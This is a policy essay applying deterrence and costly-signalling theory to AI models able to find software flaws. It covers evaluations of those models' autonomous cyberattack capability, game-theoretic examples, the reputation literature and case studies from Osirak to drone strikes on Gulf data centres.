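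Showing what a model can do while keeping secret the flaws it has found only partly solves the dilemma, because a rival can still install updates, disconnect important systems and search its own code. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, made this point in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He expected a government that wanted such a model for attack to keep it quiet "so that people don't go looking for it."

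But general precautions take time. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, wrote that fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found had been repaired. He was writing nine days after the announcement, so the figure is little guide to later progress, but some of the obstacles he described will last. Operators can't stop a nuclear reactor whenever an update appears, and a repair to a shared software library may affect dozens of other programs. An opponent may therefore fix any one flaw quickly and still need years to fix most of them. By Green and Long's criteria, the ability to find flaws is better suited to disclosure than any particular flaw.

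Threatening harm also takes more than finding a flaw. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, notes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to find enough experts to run them at scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), he expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If the effects remain hard to predict, a challenger may believe that the defender can break into its networks but doubt that the attack would do much damage.

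### Do these disclosures deter anyone?

Anthropic said it wanted to help defenders, and OpenAI was applying its own safety rules. Neither company presented its disclosure as a threat or named an act that would bring retaliation. The announcements may still have raised foreign governments' estimates of U.S. capability, which is one part of a deterrent threat, but they contained no information about U.S. willingness to use it.

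Buchanan accepted that a model like Mythos has "some brandishing value or maybe even deterrent value", because it raises the status of the country that has it. But he still thought cyber operations were better suited to quietly gathering information and preparing the ground than to sending signals. Libicki (2018) was similarly sceptical before these models existed. He imagined an aggressor who trusts its air defences until its own specialists warn that American hackers could switch them off. The hackers add to deterrence by making an air raid more likely to succeed, but he called this a second- or third-order consideration that was unlikely to weigh heavily with the aggressor's leaders. A better hacking model would strengthen the specialists' warning, but it would not make the leaders more likely to listen.

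Krishnan argues the opposite, that Mythos calls all earlier thinking about cyber deterrence into question. He says such models could give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have. His argument is mainly about how widely the capability will spread, and he gives no example of a government that changed its plans because it feared a model. If he is right about the spread, deterrence may become harder, because a defender will face many more potential attackers, including criminals with little it can retaliate against.

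*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports experimental evidence from 394 games of Tantalus, a wargame, with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, then received any threats from the others, and could change the action before it took effect. The researchers could therefore see plans that players dropped because of a threat, which historians can rarely do. Threats of cyber retaliation changed players' plans less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that players saw the two kinds of punishment differently, not that they doubted the threatener's capability.

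In the inequality, this suggests a small *C*, the challenger's loss, rather than a small *c*. If so, better proof of what a model can do will add little deterrence unless it also persuades the opponent that the damage would be severe. The inference may not apply to real governments, because players in a game risk nothing outside it. If the rules also revealed each side's weapons, the game did not test the problem of secrecy.

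A rival may respond to a display of capability by building the same thing, whether or not the display also makes it more cautious. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, a 2020 exchange between Allison, Herzog and colleagues, had already raised the general danger that disclosing a secret capability helps the technology spread. Imitation was one reported response to Mythos. The Chinese security company 360 revealed its own system, Tulongfeng, which OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment* treats as part of Beijing's response.

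### Measuring the capability

Nobody has a measure of an AI model's offensive capability comparable to a warhead's yield or a count of launchers, and evaluation results depend heavily on how evaluators set up the test.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later round of testing in which a newer version of Mythos Preview, under the same product name, finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, chance could also explain the difference from the earlier three in ten. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the scores alone cannot establish an improvement. The stronger evidence is that the newer version also completed a second simulated network,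 Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

Measured capability also depends on the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each simulated attack, and expected that a larger budget would have produced better results. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it capped the budget at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Even under this cap, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, so those results can establish a minimum level of capability but not how far the model exceeds it.

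The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A government deciding whether to fear the model would want to know this, since its military networks are presumably better defended than a small company's. A cautious government might assume the worst, while one that badly wants to act can dismiss the tests as too easy.

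Conventional weapons can be hard to judge too. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Soviet warships, their decks crowded with missiles and antennas, looked more formidable than American ships that were actually better. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that an opponent doesn't need to measure them precisely. Misjudging a warhead's yield by a factor of two would make little difference to a government considering the loss of its capital.

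### A lead of months

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. According to Krishnan, Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and he considered the upper figure optimistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took less time than that. By May 2026 it had finished AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview.

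Estimates for China are less certain. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China will have such models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "months, if not now weeks" away from comparable frontier AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Officials who want faster action on cyber defence have a reason to stress the shorter estimates.

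A short lead matters more for software than it did for the bomb. When the Soviet Union built its own nuclear weapons, American ones still worked. But a country with an equally good hacking model can search its own systems and repair the flaws that its rival's model would find before the rival can use them. The four ways in from the earlier example are then no longer independent. If the challenger's model finds one, it will probably find the others, so having four may be little better than having one.

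A lead of months can still mean a large gap in capability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If two countries both followed that trend eleven months apart, the trailing country's models could handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the leader's. Nobody knows how many flaws the leader could find that the other country could not. The leader would also have to keep building new models to stay ahead, since a patient challenger could otherwise wait for the threat to weaken.

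### Private owners

Governments own nuclear warheads, but Mythos and Astra belong to companies, which decided how to describe them and who could use them. Companies have their own reasons to publicise a capability. OpenAI regards selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so a foreign government may discount its claims as marketing.

Owners may also want to repair flaws that a government would rather keep. The United States has a formal procedure, the vulnerabilities equities process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or save it for intelligence and attack. Buchanan described Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run such a process. Anthropic's stated aim was to favour defenders. Each resulting repair removes a possible means of punishment, though it may also strengthen deterrence by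 denial.

The American government has some control over the companies. In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber agency CISA to set classified benchmarks for the models' cyber capabilities. It also asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Classified results would help American officials judge the models but would not inform a rival, so the government would still have to decide what to reveal. Later that month the commerce secretary told Anthropic that its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were subject to export restrictions, according to Telegraph India's *Five Eyes rings AI cyber war alarm*.

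Intelligence agencies had early access to those two models, and Anthropic employees were working with the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the United States could use such models in a conflict. It would be less sure whether Anthropic would agree to a particular attack, or whether Washington could compel it to. Because some Silicon Valley firms have refused military work, a challenger has reason to set *c* somewhat lower than the test results alone would suggest.

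## Willingness: commitments and costly signals

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so a government whose threat has failed to deter may prefer not to act. It can still say beforehand that it will fight, because saying so requires no sacrifice. A government that really would fight will say the same thing, so the challenger can't tell the two apart from their statements. Words alone therefore do little to raise *w*, the challenger's belief that the defender will act.

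### Schelling's answers

Schelling thought that a threatener could make its threats more believable by restricting its own future choices. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, quotes Schelling's advice to "leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. The most drastic way is to make retreat impossible. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy that sees the fire knows this. A treaty has a weaker effect because a country can still back out, though abandoning one ally gives its other allies reason to doubt it.

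A tripwire is a small force that an attacker would have to harm. The American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Sacks notes that Snyder called such troops a "plate-glass window" that an aggressor must break.

Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. He imagined two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull the other down. Similarly, a president who would never choose nuclear war might send warships close to the other side's and accept a small risk that a collision or a frightened officer starts one. A small risk of a very large harm may be enough to deter, but the threatener must take that risk too.

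Reiter also counts leaders who appear mad and machines that retaliate automatically among such devices. He argues, however, that governments avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. The North Atlantic Treaty fits his argument, since it obliges each member to assist an ally under attack, but only by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Schelling may still be right about what would make a threat most believable. But if Reiter is right about how governments behave, most real commitments make retreat damaging but still possible, and their credibility depends on how damaging retreat would be.

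### Fearon's signalling model

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a signal costly. Sinking costs means spending resources now, for example to mobilise troops, whatever happens afterwards. Tying hands means creating a penalty that the leader suffers only by backing down. The usual example is a public promise that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost.

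In a simplified form, the game has four steps:

1. The defender learns how much it values what is at stake. The challenger knows only the odds.
2. The defender sends a signal or stays silent, and the challenger sees which.
3. The challenger attacks or holds back.
4. If the challenger attacks, the defender fights or gives way.

Suppose the dispute is over a small island belonging to the defender's ally. A resolute defender would lose 20 if the island were taken, and an irresolute one would lose 4. Fighting would save the island, but either kind of defender would lose 12 by fighting, so the resolute one would fight and the irresolute one would give way. The challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 15 if the defender fights, so it holds back only if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%. It initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defender is resolute.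 Both kinds of defender will promise to fight, so a promise leaves the estimate at 30% and the challenger attacks.

The defender can now mobilise troops at a cost of 5. A resolute defender will pay 5 to avoid a war that would cost it 12, but an irresolute one won't pay 5 to keep an island that it values at 4. A challenger that sees the mobilisation can conclude that the defender is resolute. If mobilising cost only 3, the challenger could conclude much less, because an irresolute defender could also gain by mobilising.

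Alternatively, the defender can publicly vow to fight, with a penalty of 10 for breaking the vow. The irresolute defender would then lose 14 by giving way (4 for the island and 10 for the penalty) but only 12 by fighting, so it would fight. Unlike the mobilisation, which only revealed what the defender would have done anyway, the vow changes what it will do. The challenger can see this and holds back, so the defender loses nothing. A penalty of 5 would be too small, because the irresolute defender would lose only 9 by giving way.

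The table adds one complication, which is that one challenger in ten attacks whatever it expects the defender to do.

| | Words alone | Mobilising at a cost of 5 | Vowing with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the signal | Both kinds of defender | Resolute only | Both kinds of defender |
| Challenger's *w* after the signal | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Average cost to the defender | 6.4 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
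| Chance of war | 30% | 3% | 10% |

This matches Fearon's finding that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. The risk is greater because a defender that has made the vow must fight even for an island it does not much want.

A costly signal can reduce the risk of war even when it is not costly enough to rule out bluffing. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) models a game in which a government makes a demand and its opponent can resist. When escalating doesn't reduce the government's payoff, the opponent resists half the time. When escalating reduces a tough government's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 7, weak governments bluff as often as before, but the opponent resists only 15% of the time, so the risk of war falls by 70%.

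In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending a costly signal and then backing down when challenged. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) found that this result depends on treating the two kinds of cost separately. A real mobilisation costs money and also improves the chance of winning, and a model that includes both effects allows some bluffing.

### Which costs persuade people?

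*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Installment costs are payments that the sender must make in future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are payments made in advance that the sender partly recovers by carrying out the threat. For example, a war would cost a government less if it had already bought the weapons.

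Quek then tested all four on 1,707 American adults. They read that country X had threatened war unless country Z left a disputed territory, and that the cost of the threat to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
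| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one. Only reducible costs made a threat more convincing at both levels, and for installment costs even the difference between 0 and 10 could have been due to chance. The free threats scored from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording evidently affected the scores, and comparing them within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. The participants also knew exactly what each signal had cost, which a government rarely does.

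The Cuban missile crisis provides an example of reducible costs. In October 1962 the United States evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo Bay, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, though neither would have helped win a battle. The hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement. It arrived with news that American forces had gone on higher alert, so nobody can say how much it contributed to his decision.

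The evidence for audience costs is weaker. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

### Cyber operations as signals

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), Erica Borghard, who now publishes as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan examine whether states can coerce each other through computer networks. They argue that cyber operations are poor signals because they are secret, easy to deny, hard to tell apart from spying and often cheap. Fearon's model helps explain why each of these traits matters.

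Secrecy hides the effort that would make a cyber operation a costly signal. A team may have spent years getting into a power company's network, but this can't impress a government that never finds the intrusion or mistakes its effects for a breakdown. Deniability also removes the penalty for backing down, since a government that has not admitted to an operation has made no promise that its voters could hold it to.

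The most serious problem with using intrusions as signals may be their overlap with spying. An intruder needs much the same access to copy files as to destroy them, and governments break into their rivals' networks for intelligence whether or not they would ever attack. If the intelligence is worth as much as the intrusion costs, an irresolute government will break in as readily as a resolute one, so the intrusion is not evidence of resolve.

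A state can make a cyber signal more costly by giving something up. If it reveals a way into a rival's network and the rival closes it, the state loses that access, though the rival still has to guess how much it was worth. AI models that find software flaws quickly would make each flaw less valuable to the state holding it, so giving one up would be weaker evidence of that state's resolve, even though its hacking capability could improve.

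Secrecy can also be an advantage, because a covert act can send a message to the target alone. The New York Times reported that in October 2018, before the American midterm elections, US Cyber Command messaged Russian operatives directly to tell them it had identified them. Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* shows that a threat can convey information even when it is private and has no built-in cost, because the other state may respond by arming, finding allies or striking first, and a government that isn't serious has little reason to run that risk. His *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites Shuhei Kurizaki's finding that states make private threats to avoid arousing public feeling in the country they threaten. A leader can give way without humiliation if the public doesn't know about the threat.

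Private cyber signals are therefore possible, but the target has to recognise the sender and understand what the sender wants. A message left on a server raises *c* by proving access, but it is weaker evidence that the sender is ready to do damage. In *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (2023), Borghard and Lonergan call some of the scepticism about cyber deterrence misplaced and argue that the mistake is to borrow the nuclear model of punishment. According to Lonergan (2022), the cyber strategist Michael Fischerkeller considers deterrence itself unworkable between rivals who are constantly in each other's networks, and expects them to settle limits through repeated contact instead.

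### Promises about AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. They use the same four kinds of cost as Quek and give examples of each:

- **Tying hands:** policy statements on AI, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models
- **Sunk costs:** licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities
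- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres
- **Reducible costs:** investment in models whose workings people can interpret, which may pay for itself later

Most of these signals support a promise of safety or restraint, whereas a deterrent threat promises retaliation. The logic of costly signals applies to both. CSET tested the idea on military AI, on the American promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties, and on companies' release of language models. Events since 2023 have weakened several of these commitments.

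In January 2023 the Pentagon issued the first major update to its autonomous weapons policy since 2012 (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The State Department published a political declaration on responsible military AI the following month. By April 2026 the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War, was calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed". ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) therefore asks Congress to write a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions into law. A statute would bind the department more firmly than its own policy, which it can rewrite at any time.

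Civilian policy was even easier to reverse. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and *Costly signaling* (Daniels 2023) discussed it as a case of governments making their intentions clear. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. This did him little political harm, because his voters did not expect him to keep his predecessor's promises. A rival trying to predict what the United States will do in five years should probably discount any commitment that one president can make alone.

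The company case compared OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release Claude until March 2023. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush to market. Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this favourable account of its competitor, so the usual suspicion of commercial bias doesn't apply. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had held back to avoid starting a race, and the decision lost it the market lead. The loss makes the explanation more believable, though a company might also delay a product because it isn't ready.

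Anthropic's restraint did not become a firm commitment. When the company released a stronger model in March 2024, participants in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued about whether Amodei had promised an investor not to "meaningfully advance the frontier", but they had no agreed text to consult. Breaking a promise that nobody can quote brings almost no penalty, because the audience first has to agree that there was a promise.

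Anthropic did put a different promise in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent", though it acknowledged that the company had technically reserved the right to change the policy. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety". Anthropic evidently preferred such criticism to keeping the pledge, so the criticism was like a penalty of 5 in the island example, where 10 was necessary.

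*The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that Anthropic gave up sales again two months later, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though it published a 244-page description of the model. But Quek points out that installment costs are weaker evidence when the sender can stop paying them, and Anthropic could change its mind about this model as it did about the policy.

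A foreign government also has to work out whether a company's signals reflect its home state's policy. CSET thought that matching messages from government and industry could strengthen each other, but in June 2026 the messages did not match for long. The US government restricted foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, partly relaxed the restrictions, and then lifted them less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces the reversals. A rival might have inferred from any one of these decisions how dangerous Washington thought the models were, but together they mostly showed that Washington had not made up its mind about the danger.

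Rivals can struggle to tell civilian AI from military AI, much as they struggle to tell spying from attack. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make a state's intentions hard to read because it can cheaply convert civilian models to military use. A government that builds a large data centre spends an enormous sum it cannot recover, but it would do so for commercial reasons anyway, so a rival learns little about its willingness to fight.

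### How the other side reads a signal

A costly signal can still fail if the recipient misunderstands what the sender wants. The Chinese term *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", also covers compellence. According to the English edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, its purpose is both to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to persuade the opponent of what it ought to do. Sacks writes that American military leaders distinguish deterrence from compellence and treat deterrence as an end in itself, while Chinese authors see it as a step towards further political goals.

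If China displayed a swarm of armed drones near Taiwan, its planners might intend both to discourage a declaration of independence and to push the island towards unification. An American official who saw only a deterrent would conclude that preserving the status quo would satisfy Beijing, while one who saw compellence would expect further demands. Conversely, if the United States displayed a new weapon to prevent an attack, Chinese officials who think in terms of *weishe* might look for the concession it was meant to extract. They would then be less likely to believe that refraining from attack would be enough.

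The difference in vocabulary is easy to exaggerate, since Chinese leaders can presumably tell "don't move" from "leave" when either is stated clearly. The danger of misunderstanding is greatest with wordless signals such as exercises, weapons tests and intrusions.

AI may also change how governments judge one another's resolve. Patrick Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, warns that bluffing could become difficult if an adversary believes its AI can predict what the United States will do. He cites a Chinese military research paper from December 2023 describing experiments with commercial language models to outwit opposing forces. An opponent that trusts such predictions might ignore both American statements and costly signals.

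Cronin himself cautions that everything depends on the data, and he thinks AI could as easily create false confidence as an accurate view of the danger. Nuclear-armed states have had few serious crises, each involving different leaders, so there is little data on the cases that matter most. A model trained on a president's speeches may learn to predict how he talks about war but not whether he would fight one.

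In the island example, misplaced trust in a prediction system could raise the chance of war. The challenger starts with a 50% estimate that the defender is resolute, and it holds back because this is above the 40% threshold. It then consults a system that it believes is 90% accurate but that actually answers at random. Half the time the system labels the defender irresolute, and the challenger's estimate of *w* falls to 10%, so it attacks. Half of the defenders it attacks are in fact resolute and fight. Leaving aside challengers that would attack regardless, the chance of war rises from zero to 25%, even though neither side's weapons or resolve have changed.

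## Demonstrated willingness: reputation and the record of attacks

A government that has carried out past threats may have less need for costly signals, because opponents can look at what it did. Scholars have debated for decades whether opponents learn from such actions. The debate matters for software and AI because states have already attacked rivals' technology programmes and, more recently, commercial data centres. Anyone who threatens another such attack will rely partly on that record.

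### Is a reputation worth fighting for?

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling counted reputation among the few things worth fighting over. He called it "face", meaning what other countries expect a country to do. He thought the United States fought in Korea more for its reputation than for South Korea. President Truman had likewise warned that leaving the attack unanswered would encourage aggression elsewhere. This reasoning assumes that a country's commitments depend on one another, so that a retreat in Asia would lead Soviet leaders to expect a retreat in Europe.

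Political scientists who searched the historical record for such reasoning found little of it. Ted Hopf reported that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offered a psychological explanation. People tend to blame an adversary's character when it does something they dislike and to credit circumstances when it does something they want. A country that stands firm can therefore gain a reputation for resolve, but one that retreats doesn't gain a reputation for weakness, because its rival attributes the retreat to the situation.

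In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He found that both groups predicted what an opponent would do from its current power and how much it had at stake, not from its record of backing down. Between 1958 and 1961 Khrushchev let his own deadlines over Berlin pass, yet American officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. If Press is right, a country that fights to protect its reputation loses lives without making its threats more credible.

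### The statistical evidence

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that these critics had looked for reputation's effects too late. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used the opponent's past conduct to estimate how much it cares about the issue. They then talk about the opponent's interests and may never mention the earlier events that shaped their estimate.

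Argentina's invasion of the Falklands is their example. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that ever since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had preferred making deals to using force, most recently over Rhodesia. He formed this view before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis that followed would miss it. He was wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands, but the case shows that a reputation can influence a decision even when it predicts the other side's response poorly.

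If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, reputation should mainly affect whether countries start disputes. They tested this on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded without fighting or had fought and won. A past outcome counted fully in the following year and lost a tenth of its weight every year after that. They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the target had recently been in.

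The table compares a country that did something the previous year with one that had not done it for ten years.

| What the country did | Its risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded without fighting | More than twice as high |
| Yielded, counting only challengers it had not yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory | More than 15 times as high, for challenges over territory |
| Fought and won | About a third lower |

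The first row contradicts Mercer, who did not expect reputations for weakness to form between adversaries. But the results don't fully support Schelling either, because the effect was weaker for countries that had only watched. Yielding over issues other than territory had no statistically clear effect on later challenges over territory. A country's record still affected later challenges after its leader changed.

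Such a correlation could have another cause. A country whose army is decaying may yield more often and also attract more challenges, even if nobody remembers that it yielded. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly addressed this by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between pairs but not the effect of a recent decline. Even if yielding doubles the chance of a challenge from a particular rival this year, preventing a rise from, say, 0.5% to 1% may not be worth a war.

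The two camps disagree less than they appear to. *What American Credibility Myth?*, by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, added that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that hold firm. A critic replying in the same publication agreed that a state's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The remaining dispute is over how far a lesson from one conflict applies to another.

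### What an earlier attack reveals

In the island example from the discussion of costly signals, the challenger put the chance that the defender was resolute at 30% and would hold back only if that estimate rose above 40%. Suppose the challenger now considers how the defender behaved in an earlier dispute. The percentages in the second and third columns are hypothetical, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

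| Earlier dispute | Chance a resolute defender would have fought | Chance an irresolute defender would have fought | New estimate if it fought | New estimate if it backed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar to this one | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Somewhat similar | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Against an easy target | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |

A defender that has fought in a very similar dispute deters the challenger, while one that has fought in a somewhat similar dispute narrowly fails to. Beating an easy target does not change the challenger's estimate of the defender's resolve, because an irresolute defender would have done the same. An attack is therefore evidence of resolve only if a less determined state would have been unlikely to carry it out.

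A state that bombs or sabotages a technology programme usually cares more about destroying the programme than about its reputation. The attack may show willingness even if it does no lasting damage, and a damaging attack may still fail to deter anyone afterwards. The best-known cases are also limited as evidence, because none was an attack by one nuclear power on another's core programme.

### Osirak, 1981

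On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq had started it up. Israel acted openly, and its prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States delayed deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. Israel showed that it would risk its pilots and its relations with Washington. But Iraq was already at war with Iran and could not retaliate on a comparable scale, so the raid was much weaker evidence of what Israel would do against a stronger opponent.

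The raid destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, found that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons, and that Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by starting a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme before Iraq had a bomb. Defenders of the raid can reply that the delay mattered, because a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been much harder to expel from Kuwait. The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, which nobody can know.

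Syria later built a reactor in secret, with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in 2007. Iran put its enrichment plant at Natanz underground and built another, Fordow, inside a mountain. Both governments knew about Osirak and seem to have learned to hide or protect their programmes rather than give them up. The Osirak raid may still have deterred other governments, but one that never started a programme for fear of Israel would have left few traces of its decision.

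### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Outsiders estimate that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet showed that software could damage a guarded industrial plant, but it did not take away Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

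Stuxnet was also an ambiguous sign of willingness. Iran's leaders could conclude that their enemies were willing to sabotage the nuclear programme, or that those enemies were using sabotage because they did not want to bomb it. Journalists later reported that one American aim was to persuade Israel that an air strike was unnecessary. A government that was reluctant to fight might have used Stuxnet as readily as a determined one, so the operation belongs closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

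After Stuxnet, Iran kept enriching uranium and built up its own hacking forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks between 2011 and 2013. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations. Stuxnet may have bought time for those, but there is little sign that fear of more sabotage led Iran to agree.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

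Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Successive presidents had said they would not let Iran get a nuclear weapon, but this was the first time the United States had openly attacked the programme. The American attack is much clearer evidence of willingness than Stuxnet. However, Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences, so attacking took less determination than it would have a month earlier.

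The damage is still in dispute. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon's estimate in July was up to two years. Inspectors lost track of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, which made it harder to judge what was left of the programme.

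On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Either the earlier strikes had not changed Iranian policy enough to satisfy them, or they now wanted more than an end to the nuclear programme.

Iran's reputation may have played a part. In June 2025 it responded to the American bombing by firing missiles at a single American base in Qatar, with advance warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day. An attacker could have inferred from this that Iran would respond mildly again. That would fit Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings, although nobody outside the two governments knows how they weighed it. In 2026, like Britain in 1982, Iran responded more forcefully than its earlier conduct suggested. Its missiles and drones hit airports, ports and residential areas in the Gulf, according to Profit's *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes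 damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026).

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

The Iranian attacks also damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, on Sunday 1 March. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quoted the company's vague first statement that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", and counted about 60 services out of action. Late on Monday, AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). It listed structural damage and disrupted power, and firefighting did further damage.

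AWS divides each region into separate sites, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. The attack took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*) and disrupted banking, payments and food delivery. AWS expected the recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026) and urged customers to move critical work out of the region (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*).

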